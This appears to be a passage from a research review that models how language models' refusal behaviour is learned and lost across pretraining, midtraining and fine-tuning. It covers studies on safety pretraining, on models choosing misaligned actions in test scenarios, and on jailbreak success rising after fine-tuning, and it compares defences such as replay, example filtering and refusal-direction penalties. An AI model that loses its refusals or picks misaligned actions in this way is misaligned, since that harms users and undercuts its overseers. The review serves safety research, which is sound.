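In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report the result that looks most like the two-process prediction. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text after rewriting harmful passages with explanations and adding refusal dialogues and moral lessons. After ordinary instruction tuning with some safety data, both these models and normally pretrained ones had attack success rates near zero. Fine-tuning on school mathematics then raised the rate to 38.8% for the normally pretrained model and to 20.0% for the model pretrained on all three kinds of safety text.

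They also inserted a warning tag into harmful pretraining text and used a decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to the tag. This lowered the rate after fine-tuning to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in instruction tuning. The models with early tags had also seen far more of them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the number of tags. In the two-process model, too, seeing more tags would be enough to explain the result.

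A single process would also explain this. Models with rates near zero can have very different log-odds margins, and a model with a higher margin takes longer to lose its refusals. Another finding from Maini and colleagues fits neither account. Pretraining only on the safest text left the model less safe after fine-tuning than the normal model, with a rate of 43.8%, although both had the same refusal training. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. This explanation concerns what the model can represent rather than how fast it learns or forgets.

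Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety data was introduced, using the same kinds of data. Their models trained on 600 billion tokens, with the safety data added from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60% or never. Before it was added, the models saw only safe text. If longer exposure builds up a larger slow state, adding the data earlier should leave more safety behaviour after fine-tuning.

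The best starting point depended on how the models generated text. With the decoding method that uses the warning tags, starting at 0% was best after fine-tuning on mathematics, as predicted. With standard sampling, starting at about 20% was best. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data didn't consistently make a model safer, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the pattern. The error bands appear to cover only repeated sampling from the same models, so a second pretraining run might change how neighbouring starting points rank.

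Changes in representation could explain why the tag-based method works better when it starts early, without the need for a second speed of learning. Sam and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these separated safe from harmful text best when tagged data was present from the beginning. A decoding method that relies on the tag benefits directly from this separation.

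### The same documents at different times

*Alignment Pretraining* compared late and continuous exposure more directly. The project trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. Depending on the model, the documents appeared throughout training, only in midtraining (the last 9% of base training, which used selected data), or only in an extra stage that made up the last 1%. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table gives the share of test questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

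| Synthetic documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI, last 1% only | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AI, last 1% only | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, the latest documents had the strongest effect in both directions, although the late doses were about ten times smaller. This matches the prediction that the last stage dominates at first. But the late documents also made up half of the text in the extra stage, compared with about 1% elsewhere. At that concentration, a single process would also give them a large immediate effect.

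Neither the length nor the recency of exposure to the documents about aligned AI accounts for all the results. After post-training, the documents worked best when they had appeared throughout training. Their effect also faded least in that case, with misalignment rising by 4 percentage points compared with 18 and 14 for the later doses, which looks like a slow state. But a tenth of the data, placed in the last 1% of training, worked almost as well, and the midtraining dose did worse than the one that followed it.

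The results for the documents about misaligned AI contradict the prediction. The longest exposure should have left the most misalignment after post-training, but it left less than the later doses did, and even less than no synthetic documents at all. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that early exposure to undesirable behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which is another explanation based on representation. With one training run per condition, some of these differences could also be due to chance.

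The project then fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment stayed close to its level after post-training, rather than returning to its level at the end of pretraining as elasticity would suggest. If the early documents had left a slow state that post-training only masked, this fine-tuning could have let that state reappear, although it was not a true error clamp.

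Minder and colleagues removed the difference in dose by training two models on exactly the same set of tokens. One trained on the assistant's comments from the beginning of pretraining. The other trained on the same comments only in midtraining, with the original documents as context. At the larger of two scales (3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens), the early model chose the safer option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas 19 percentage points more often and scored 14 points higher on the hard questions about the constitution. The late model resisted jailbreaks as well as the early model or slightly better.

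The split between values and refusals somewhat resembles the one between slow and fast states. A third model, which was trained on the comments both early and late, combined the strengths of the other two, as would be expected under the motor model when training is both long and recent. But the doses still differed in one respect, because midtraining was the final cooldown phase, in which the learning rate normally falls towards zero, and a token moves the weights less at a lower rate. Early comments could also have shaped features that the model used for the rest of its training.

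Minder and colleagues trained the models further on 60,000 chemistry examples to test how well each kind of learning lasted. Attack success on one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Values weakened in every model. The models with early comments still scored higher on values, but they had also scored higher before the chemistry training, so this doesn't show that they forgot more slowly. The researchers had to score these models with a different answer format, which makes changes over time hard to measure.

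### A small last stage

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found the most extreme effect of the last stage. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about an invented shipping business. The documents described dispatchers who assign crews either by a charter of rules or by price. After instruction tuning, the model saw 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

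Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew lowered this to 13%. In the opposite experiment, a model trained on documents about price chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time after training on the same number of examples favouring the charter. The conflicting examples contained 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), so the midtraining data were more than 2,000 times as large. Increasing the amount of midtraining data changed behaviour much less than changing the mix of examples did.

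A single process explains this equally well. Only the 164 examples distinguished between the two motives, since the others were compatible with both. A model confident of the opposite answer also produces a large error on each of those 164.

Some effects of the midtraining survived. In ordinary conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Its choices had also become sensitive to price, and it followed the charter less as the extra cost grew. This would be expected if the charter still influenced its choices but competed with cost. In that case, a log-odds margin would measure the remaining influence better than the share of choices does. Baines and colleagues didn't test whether the model would relearn the charter faster than a control, so whether a slow state exists remains an open question.

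Two other papers show why the most recent training needs separate treatment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) added documents about compassion after the main pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B and cautions that the documents may have been more salient because they came late. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) taught models to comment on the safety of their own text, either in post-training alone or in pretraining as well. Both versions withstood benign fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the behaviour disappeared quickly when learned only in post-training and lasted longer when learned in both stages. The result matches the two-process prediction, but the more robust models had also received more training.

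### Supervised and preference training

The two-process model predicts that if supervised and preference training are equally strong, the later stage should dominate the score at first. The usual pipelines can't test this because they always run the stages in the same order and change several other things between them. In the Olmo 3 audit described at the beginning, the unsafe rate fell sharply in supervised fine-tuning and rose somewhat in DPO. The rise could be interference from the later stage, but the data and the loss had changed too. In the OLMo 2 example, the learning rate also dropped about twelvefold between the two stages, which lowers the error sensitivity of the later one.

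Swapping the stages would change what DPO learns from the same preference data, so it would not be a clean test either. DPO trains a model relative to a reference copy, normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. If DPO came first, the reference would be a base model that hardly answers questions. An experiment would need to fix the learning rates and the reference model in advance and compare margins as well as safe-answer rates.

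The method used in the last stage can matter even when the order of stages stays the same. Baines and colleagues gave a Gemma model the charter documents and then trained it on the ambiguous assignments in different ways. It followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 points more often after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues also cite conflicting results from other teams. One team found that the effects of midtraining persist through reinforcement learning, while another found that they tend to disappear in training for reasoning.

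### Mixed or sequential stages

The calculation with shared and cue-specific weights also applies to safety training, with the content of the prompt as the cue. The output is the margin in favour of refusing, and its target is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for ordinary ones. Each type of prompt has its own weight, and both types share a third. All three weights are equally sensitive and don't decay. The last column shows the effect of further training on ordinary prompts.

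| Training | Harmful prompts | Ordinary prompts | Harmful prompts after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types mixed | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ordinary prompts, then refusals | 1 | −0.25 | 0.63 |
| Refusals, then ordinary prompts | 0.25 | −1 | 0.25 |

Mixed training and training with refusals last give the same margin on harmful prompts, but benign fine-tuning reduces that margin only in the model trained with refusals last. The refusal stage also made that model more likely to refuse ordinary prompts. Benign fine-tuning corrects this error, and some of the correction carries over to harmful prompts through the shared weight. A model trained on the mixture already answers ordinary prompts as required, so fine-tuning has no error to correct.

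This agrees with the finding in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless examples weaken refusals mainly when the model had tended to refuse those examples. It may also help explain why LoRA fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples made Guo and colleagues' Llama models less safe if they had already been through an extra refusal-only stage, but slightly safer if they hadn't. But their Qwen models stayed almost fully safe even with that stage, so the order of the stages can't be the whole explanation.

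## Fitting the model to fine-tuning data

Searches of arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no paper that fits the one-state or two-state equations to a curve of safety behaviour. The nearest work concerns other kinds of forgetting. Luo and colleagues measured two time scales in an artificial grammar and in bilingual text. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes the forgetting of facts as two processes, a loss of access that affects all the old facts together and a slower loss of each fact separately. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) fits power laws that relate forgetting in 12 domains, such as medical papers and computer code, to the amount of fine-tuning data and the size of the model. None of these papers gives a retention factor or an error sensitivity for refusals.

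The experiment needs only a small open model and a few thousand training steps, but it is difficult to design it so that the results distinguish the two-process model from competing models.

### Choosing the measure

Near 0% and 100%, the safe-answer rate hardly responds to changes in the model. If $S$ is the probability of refusing a prompt and $m$ is the log-odds margin, then

$$\frac{dS}{dm} = S(1-S).$$

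Lowering the margin by 0.1 lowers the refusal rate by 2.5 percentage points when the model refuses half the time, but by only 0.01 points when it refuses 99.9% of the time.

Converting the measured rate back into a margin doesn't solve the problem. With $N$ sampled answers, the standard error of the converted margin is about $1/\sqrt{N\,S(1-S)}$. For 1,000 answers, that is 0.06 at a rate of 50%, but 0.3 at 99% and 1.0 at 99.9%. Computing the margin directly from the model's output probabilities is better. This takes one pass through the network per prompt and needs no sampled answers or judge.

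A margin at the first few tokens captures much of the relevant change. In the formula Huang and colleagues derive, a change at any position is weighted in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability, given the text so far, that the response will end up safe. This product is usually close to zero once a response has begun with a clear refusal. The margin still needs to be checked against full responses.

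An exploratory toy experiment from 2026 illustrates the difference between the two measures. A small transformer learned an ordinary task and a refusal behaviour, and was then fine-tuned on an unrelated task. In three nearly identical runs, the refusals stopped after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps, while the refusal margin fell smoothly from about 10 in all three, with a half-life of roughly 40 to 150 steps. The experimenter noticed this pattern only afterwards, and a tiny network with one artificial refusal behaviour is weak evidence about large models. Although the margin fell smoothly, its final value varied between runs, at 1.0, 0.8 and −6.4.

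Such erratic timing can arise because a small change in the value a margin approaches can greatly change when it crosses zero. Suppose a margin starts at 10 and approaches −0.5 with a half-life of 100 steps. It crosses zero after about 440 steps. If it approaches −0.01 instead, it crosses after about 1,000 steps, although the two curves never differ by more than 0.5. In the larger model that Asif and Amiri tested, the behaviour didn't lag like this.

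The margin suits a linear model better than the rate does, but the training error still isn't linear in it. With cross-entropy loss, each refusal example raises the margin by less than the one before. On an ordinary plot, a single process therefore looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one, and the standard equations would probably attribute it to two states. The fit should therefore replace the linear error with

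$$e(n) = y(n) - \frac{1}{1+e^{-m(n)}},$$

where $y$ is 1 for safe training answers and 0 for unsafe ones. The one-state model needs the same change, or the comparison will favour two states for the wrong reason.

The choice of measure also affects how to test the growth law of Springer and colleagues, in which the drop in the log-probability of ideal responses grows with the fourth power of training time. The margin doesn't start at an optimum, so to first order it changes in proportion to the weights' displacement instead of its square. The same mechanism would therefore lower the margin with the square of training time, and testing the margin for a fourth power would lead someone to wrongly reject the theory.

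### A schedule of blocks

The experiment starts by measuring the model's baseline margins on a few hundred harmful prompts and some ordinary ones, before any safety training. The model then undergoes safety training, which is short in some runs and long in others. Next, reversal training teaches the model to comply, and stops when its margins return to the baseline. As far as possible, the margins should match the baseline on each prompt, since the averages can be equal even when individual prompts differ widely.

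The experimenter can then copy the model, which is impossible with a human learner. One copy goes through a zero-gradient block, the closest equivalent of an error clamp. Another trains on refusals again, and a third continues the reversal. All three start from identical weights, so any differences between them come from the blocks that follow. A control model without the earlier safety training, matched on the same prompts, goes through the same blocks.

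Measuring a language model also disturbs its learning less than measuring a person does. To track learning, Smith and colleagues replaced about one in seven force-field trials with an error-clamp trial, and each one let the learned states decay slightly. Testing a checkpoint doesn't change its weights, so the experimenter can test after every training step.

This matters most at the start of each block. Guo and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals within 25 steps, and a fast state like the one in the motor model would halve in less than two steps. Testing after each of the first 50 steps and then at widening intervals would detect both a fast state and a curve that starts slowly and accelerates.

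### Estimating the constants

The usual method, least squares, finds the constants that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the measured and predicted outputs. To estimate their uncertainty, Smith and colleagues drew 14 people at random from their 14 participants, allowing repeats, then averaged the sample's data and fitted the model again. They did this 1,000 times and used the middle 95% of the estimates as the confidence interval.

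For a language model, the equivalent of a human participant is a complete training run with its own random seed. Checkpoints from the same run can't be treated as separate participants, because a batch that pushes the weights off course also affects every later checkpoint. Three runs, a common number in this field, give only ten different bootstrap resamples, compared with about 20 million for 14 participants. A bootstrap interval from three runs is therefore nearly meaningless, and ten runs would be a sensible minimum.

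Another weakness of least squares is that it assumes learning is deterministic and all the scatter comes from measurement. *The Role of Error-Based Learning in Movement and Stillness* (Albert, 2020) examines this problem in detail. It adds randomness to both the learning and the movement, and estimates the constants by expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that Albert and Shadmehr published for this purpose in 2018. EM estimates the course of the hidden states from the data and the current constants, then finds the constants that make the data and these estimated states most likely. It repeats these two steps until the likelihood stops improving.

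Albert used least squares and EM to fit the two-state model to data from 20 people who had adapted to a cursor rotated by 30 degrees. The fitted curves looked almost the same, but the hidden states differed. For eight people, least squares gave the slow state a retention factor above 1, so it would grow even without errors. For five, it produced a slow state that did not respond to errors and acted as a constant offset. EM produced neither result for anyone.

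To compare the two methods' accuracy, Albert simulated 1,000 learners with known hidden states for each of four schedules. Least squares fit the visible behaviour about 10% more closely than EM but usually recovered the hidden states less accurately. When the disturbance was introduced gradually, its hidden-state errors were more than 275% larger than EM's. The table shows how often each method gave the slow state an impossible retention factor above 1.

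| Simulated schedule | Least squares | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden disturbance only | 44.8% | 15.2% |
| Gradual disturbance, then clamp | 54.0% | 6.4% |
| Sudden disturbance, clamp, washout | 19.6% | 1.3% |
| Disturbance, reversal and clamp, with breaks | 5.2% | 0.7% |

The schedule mattered about as much as the method. Even least squares rarely failed in this way when the schedule included a reversal, a clamp and breaks, while a single learning curve was often not enough for EM. Most published safety curves resemble the first row, so refitting them would reveal little about hidden states.

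EM had an advantage in the simulations because the simulated learners had exactly the kinds of noise that it assumes. On the real data, the model with noisy learning scored better for 14 of the 20 people on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Noisy learning is a natural assumption for language models too, because they train on random batches. People see where their hand went, so in Albert's model a random error in a movement affects what they learn from it. That part needs changing for language models, because sampling noise in a safety test has no effect on the next training step.

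*To learn or not to learn?* uses EM on data from people practising movements at home. It warns that least squares can give biased or overconfident estimates when data are sparse, noisy or irregular. It also compares the learning model with one that has no memory, in which performance depends only on that day's practice. A safety experiment could include an equally simple baseline in which the margin is constant apart from noise.

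Fitting each run separately and fitting the average can lead to different conclusions, as they did for Coltman and colleagues. A hierarchical model is a compromise that estimates constants for every run but assumes that they come from a common distribution. *Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Affects Fast But Not Slow Adaptive Processes* fits a hierarchical version of the two-state model. The fit reproduces the main features of the learning curves but shows less spontaneous recovery than either the patients or the healthy participants did. A good overall fit can therefore miss spontaneous recovery, which is the effect that distinguishes the two-process model.

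### Different mechanisms with the same curve

It is hard to separate a sum of exponentials into its parts. The mathematician Cornelius Lanczos gave an example in the 1950s, rescaled here to a safety margin that falls from 10 to 0. Suppose the margin is the sum of three exponentials that start at 6.20, 3.42 and 0.38 and shrink with time constants of 12, 20 and 60 steps. (An exponential shrinks to 37% of its value in one time constant.) The sum of two exponentials that start at 8.76 and 1.21, with time constants of 13.5 and 38 steps, stays within 0.03 of the first curve. Ordinary variation between runs would hide such a difference, so a good fit with two exponentials doesn't show that there are two processes, or that either has the estimated speed.

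Some mechanisms can't be separated even with perfect data. A short calculation confirms that a cascade, in which the slow state learns from the fast state's output, is equivalent to the standard parallel model. Let $u$ be the fast state and $v$ the slow state of the cascade, both starting at zero:

$$u(n+1) = A_f\,u(n) + (B_f+B_s)\,e(n),$$

$$v(n+1) = A_s\,v(n) + C\,u(n), \qquad C = \frac{B_s\,(A_s-A_f)}{B_f+B_s}.$$

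The sum $u+v$ then equals the parallel model's output on every trial, for any sequence of errors. With the constants from 2006, $C$ is about 0.035. In people, only brain recordings or the effects of injuries could help decide between the parallel and cascaded models. In a network, an experimenter who had identified the weights behind the fast state could freeze them before safety training. A parallel slow state would then keep learning, faster than usual because the error would stay larger, whereas a cascaded slow state would learn nothing.

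A more troublesome equivalence arises when responses to two groups of prompts are each updated from their own error and nothing decays. With squared loss and the rates used earlier, 0.3 and 0.02 per step, a motor model reproduces the average of the two groups exactly if its slow state has $A_s = 1$ and $B_s = 0.0375$ and its fast state has $A_f = 0.84$ and $B_f = 0.1225$. The outputs agree for every sequence of safety training and reversal, so adding more reversals would not distinguish the models.

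The two models' predictions differ as soon as the error is zero. After 100 steps of safety training and five of reversal, both models have an output of 0.01. Over the next ten steps, with no error, the output rises to 0.50 in the motor model and continues towards 0.60, but it stays at 0.01 in the model with separate errors. A zero-gradient block is therefore necessary to distinguish the models, even though it is the hardest block to carry out well.

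Language models allow two checks that take less work. The first looks at individual prompts instead of their average. At the end of the reversal in this example, one group of prompts has a margin of −0.66 and the other of 0.69, so a plot of all the margins would show two clusters. This check fails if the separate errors belong to different tokens of the same response. The second compares the fitted retention factors with the training settings. Retention in a person is unknown, but under plain gradient descent it follows from the learning rate and the weight decay. If the weight decay was zero and the fit gives $A_f = 0.84$, the fast state isn't decaying in the sense of the motor model, and the estimate must reflect something else.

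### Learning rates that change during training

The equations assume constant $A$ and $B$, but both depend on the learning rate, which developers change during most training runs. They often raise it gradually over the first steps and lower it towards zero at the end. The low initial rate can make a simple exponential decline look as if it accelerates, and the low final rate can cause a slowdown that looks like the effect of a slow state.

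Suppose a single process loses 5% of its margin per step at the peak learning rate, and the learning rate then falls linearly to zero over 100 steps. About 34% of the margin is left after 25 steps, 15% after 50 and 8% at the end. At a constant learning rate, less than 1% would be left after 100 steps. The final 8% remains only because the learning rate fell to zero, though it looks like a component that resists fine-tuning.

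Plotting the margin against the sum of the learning rates so far, instead of the number of steps, removes this distortion in simple cases. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) supports this approach. In its experiments, small models learned English and then trained on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate, so their product stayed constant. This relationship fails at high rates and can't hold for forgetting caused by random noise under Adam, because that forgetting depends on the square of the rate.

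*FOREVER* (2026) instead measures time by how much the parameters change. This handles varying step sizes but also counts random movement as time, even if it doesn't affect safety. For a first experiment, the simplest solution is a constant learning rate. Repeating the schedule at half that rate would further test the fitted model, because the curves should coincide once the step counts are multiplied by the learning rate.

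Error sensitivity can drift even with a constant learning rate, because it also depends on the curvature of the loss, which changes during fine-tuning. Fitting the early and late parts of a block separately would reveal the drift. If the two estimates of $B$ differ clearly, a model with changing sensitivity may explain the data better than one with an additional state.

### Predicting blocks left out of the fit

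A model with more constants nearly always fits better, so the models should be compared by how well they predict data they were not fitted to. *Automatic, But Not Autonomous*, a study of unconscious motor learning, gives prediction as a reason for using state equations, which can predict conditions that nobody has measured, while a fitted exponential only describes the existing curve. The experimenter would fit every model to the safety training and the reversal, fix the constants, and predict the remaining blocks before looking at them. This test is stricter than the one Smith and colleagues used in 2006, which included the clamp trials in the fit and then used the fitted constants to explain findings from other experiments.

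Criteria that penalise extra constants are a weaker substitute because they usually treat every data point as independent. Hundreds of checkpoints from one run are far from independent, so these criteria can make a small improvement in fit look decisive.

*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) shows two problems with purely descriptive curves. It tracks whether an image classifier still recognises each training image, and fits an exponential, an exponential with a floor and a power law to each image's record. If the classifier never forgets an image, the record is flat and the fitted speed is meaningless, so the paper sets the forgetting rate for these images to zero and excludes them when it reports the quality of the fit. None of the three curves can follow an image that the classifier forgets and then learns again. Fits to refusal data would have the same problems with prompts that a model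 always refuses and with refusals that disappear and then return.

| Model | Late in a long decline | Relearning, compared with a matched control | Zero-gradient block | Safe examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Constant percentage loss per step | Same speed | No change | Same effect as in the control |
| Separate errors | Constant percentage loss, at the slower rate | Faster | No change | No prediction |
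| Two-process model | Constant percentage loss, at the slower rate | Faster | Rises, then fades | No prediction |
| Power law | Constant percentage loss per doubling of steps | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Context inference | Possibly a sudden switch | Faster | No change | Larger effect than in the control |

The table shows how the distance to the final level declines when the target is constant and the error is linear. The zero-gradient predictions leave out weight decay, but the two-process model still has unequal retention, which is part of its definition.

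A power law can also arise from many separate errors that each decay exponentially. If their speeds follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$, their average after $t$ steps is $1/(1+kt)$, which roughly halves with each doubling of $t$ once $t$ is large. A power-law decline would therefore suggest a broad range of speeds instead of two. A model with this range of speeds would predict faster relearning and no recovery.

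Context inference needs a different test in language models than in people. A language model carries no memory from one prompt to the next, so while its weights are fixed, only the prompt can change its estimate of the context. The experimenter could put a few refused requests before each harmful prompt and compare the reversed model with its control. Both would probably refuse more often, because models tend to continue a pattern. Only a clearly larger increase in the reversed model, which had earlier safety training, would suggest that it had kept the old behaviour for a context it no longer inferred.

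## What the dynamics imply for making alignment last

Even without a fitted model, the equations help sort methods for preserving safety behaviour by the term each would change. In the one-state version, the next training step turns a safety margin $m$ into $A\,m + B\,e$. The margin lasts longer if it starts higher, if the new training produces a smaller or opposing error $e$, or if the margin is less sensitive to that error (a smaller $B$). Earlier or longer safety training is meant to raise the starting margin, with mixed results so far. Raising the retention factor $A$ would help little, because weights barely decay during most fine-tuning.

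| Method | Term it would change | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| More varied refusals | Sensitivity of the safe-answer rate | Slower repair as well as slower loss |
| Lower learning rate | Sensitivity of every output | More training steps |
| Replay of older data | An added error that opposes drift | More computation |
| Leaving out some new examples | Size of the error | Less learning from the new data |
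| Protecting refusal directions | Effect of the new task on the margin | Fewer ways to fit the new task |
| Separate fast and slow stores | Which state absorbs the error | The fast store may be too small for the task |

### More varied refusals

Huang and colleagues predicted from their formula that a model with more varied refusals would lose them more slowly. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on the HEx-PHI prompts with four kinds of safe answer. In the narrowest dataset, every answer was the same one-sentence refusal. The second drew at random from ten such sentences. The third contained safe answers that Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt, and the fourth contained those answers rewritten by Qwen3-8B in ten styles, such as poetic, technical and witty. They then trained each model on either unsafe answers or Alpaca.

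Models trained on narrower data reached a lower safe-answer rate in the first stage. They also lost safety faster in the second stage when compared at the same safe-answer rate, even when the new data were Alpaca's harmless instructions. Huang and colleagues show this in curves averaged over three runs but don't estimate how much longer the varied refusals lasted.

The single-token formula gives an idea of how large this effect could be. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 90% of the time, the first step of training on its own ten unsafe wordings lowers the refusal rate 5.5 times as much if the model has one refusal wording as if it has ten. But the same sensitivity helps with repair. If both models refuse half the time and each trains on its own refusals again, the first step raises the refusal rate 5.5 times as much in the model with one refusal wording.

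Only the comparison between one sentence and ten isolates the effect of variety. Besides being more varied, Qwen's answers are longer and respond to each request, so they supply more training per example and may tie the refusal more closely to the harm. The experiment tested the models on the prompts they had trained on, so it doesn't show whether variety protects refusals of new requests. The earlier warm-up on Alpaca again makes the Alpaca results harder to interpret. Varied data is still an attractive option for developers because it doesn't depend on how customers fine-tune the model later.

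### Learning rates

Halving a small learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps and leaves the path of the weights almost unchanged. The linear equations therefore give no reason to expect a slower run to preserve more safety behaviour at the same performance on the new task. Noise does give a reason, because under Adam it moves a weight by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ in $t$ steps. If training stops after a fixed amount of steady movement, $\eta t = c$, the random movement is

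$$\eta\sqrt{t} = \sqrt{\eta\,c},$$

so dividing the learning rate by four halves the random movement.

The English-then-Spanish experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* are consistent with this. In models with 6 million parameters, lowering the rate for Spanish reduced the forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns, as expected once noise no longer matters.

A high learning rate in pretraining also reduced later forgetting, even among models that had reached the same loss on English. Other studies have linked high learning rates to flatter minima, where the loss curves less and error sensitivity is therefore lower. But flatness may not be enough to protect refusals, since Guo and colleagues' models lost theirs even though safety training had reduced the safety-related curvature.

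### Replaying the model's own text

Replay mixes older data into the new training. The model's error on the older data is almost zero at first but grows as the model drifts. Suppose that a new task lowers a safety margin by 0.2 per step, and that replay restores a tenth of the margin lost so far at each step. The margin then settles 2 below its starting value instead of falling throughout training.

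Few developers publish their training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks on short numbers in sequence, such as adding them and sorting their digits. With ordinary training, each new task wiped out the earlier ones. When the training data also included examples generated by a frozen copy of the model, a form of replay, the model kept all four skills. A 205-million-parameter model that moved from web text to mathematical text forgot least with a KL penalty, which discourages changes in the model's predictions on the replayed text. Self-generated text worked as well as real text. Replay also made high learning rates usable, because it prevented most of the forgetting they otherwise cause.

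It worked less well when a model had little spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without losing English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on at most about 850 tokens per parameter, so it may have spare capacity, although extrapolating from a model a thousand times smaller is risky.

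In the experiment closest to commercial fine-tuning, the experimenters trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To obtain replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. It produced text much like its pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper and an essay on Cinderella. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

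Text of this kind probably contains few refusals, so the penalty would mainly protect what the model learned before its safety training. A developer who wants to preserve refusals should also replay the model's own answers to harmful prompts. Bach and colleagues found that a KL penalty without safety data barely lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 33.5% with the penalty and 36.7% under ordinary fine-tuning.

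### Leaving out some of the new examples

Bach and colleagues instead filter the new data, because they found that examples with large gradients do the most damage. In each batch, their method first discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean. It then computes a gradient for each remaining example and trains on the ones closest to the median size, keeping a fifth of the original batch. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the four stages.

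| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Small gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Random selection is the fairest comparison, because training on fewer examples already does less damage. Selecting by gradient roughly halved the remaining rate for Llama and Qwen3 and cut it by two thirds for Qwen2.5. Task order also mattered a lot. When Llama learned the medical questions before the mathematics, the rate was only 7.8% with random selection and 1.0% with medium gradients.

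Much of the benefit may come from the first filter, which uses only the loss and keeps about 68% of a batch. In one test on Qwen3-4B, the method then used 60% of the batch, nearly everything the filter had kept, and the attack success rate was still only 6.6%. If the loss filter alone works about as well, developers could skip the gradient computation that makes training take about one and a half times as long.

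Selection also reduces learning somewhat. Right after training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B answered 69.9% of the test problems correctly, compared with 76.6% when it trained on all examples. It scored about four points lower on the medical questions after training on them. But it forgot less, and at the end of the sequence it scored 61.8% in mathematics, compared with 40.4% when it trained on all examples. Selecting examples with small gradients protected safety better than selecting those with medium gradients, but lowered average task performance by another one or two points.

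Limiting the size of gradients without removing any examples helped much less. At the best setting, Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from the content of the examples rather than the size of the steps. The optimiser may also explain the result, since AdamW's scaling cancels much of the effect of making all the gradients smaller.

### Protecting refusal directions

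Another approach keeps all the examples but restricts how the model can learn from them. In terms of the kernel, it tries to make the entry that links the new task to the safety margin smaller. Asif and Amiri do this with RefusalGuard, which freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit its hidden states. If $\Delta h$ is an edit and $P$ is the projection onto the original model's refusal directions, the training loss is

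$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P\,\Delta h\rVert^2,$$

averaged over the edited positions and summed over layers. The penalty discourages edits along the refusal directions and leaves the others free.

The benefit seems to come from the penalty itself. With the same modules and no penalty, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 7% to 41%. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it rose to only 12%, and the score on ordinary tasks fell from 78.1% to 77.2%. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the attack success rate stayed at 7%, but the task score dropped to 74.9%.

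In separate runs on mathematics, medical questions and general instructions, LoRA left Llama with attack success rates between 33% and 40%, while RefusalGuard kept them between 3.5% and 5.5%. RefusalGuard scored about two points lower on each new task. However, LoRA's attack success rates are unusually high here. Zhang and colleagues reported only 7.6% for Llama after mathematics, so the absolute benefit of such protection depends on the training setup and the judge.

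When Asif and Amiri trained Llama on ten harmful examples, RefusalGuard held the attack success rate at 2% or less, compared with about 70% under LoRA, but accuracy on the three ordinary benchmarks was 6 to 9 points lower than with LoRA. The penalty can therefore block unwanted learning, but it offers little security against attackers who control the training, because they can leave it out. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose the penalty, but it should also check for excessive refusals, since the ordinary benchmarks don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

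*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points to a weakness of penalties that average over examples. An average can hide a reversal on one group of prompts, as in the earlier example with separate errors. The paper proposes limiting the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes the model worse, so that such a reversal would count towards the limit. It replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth upper bound so that gradient descent can work with it.

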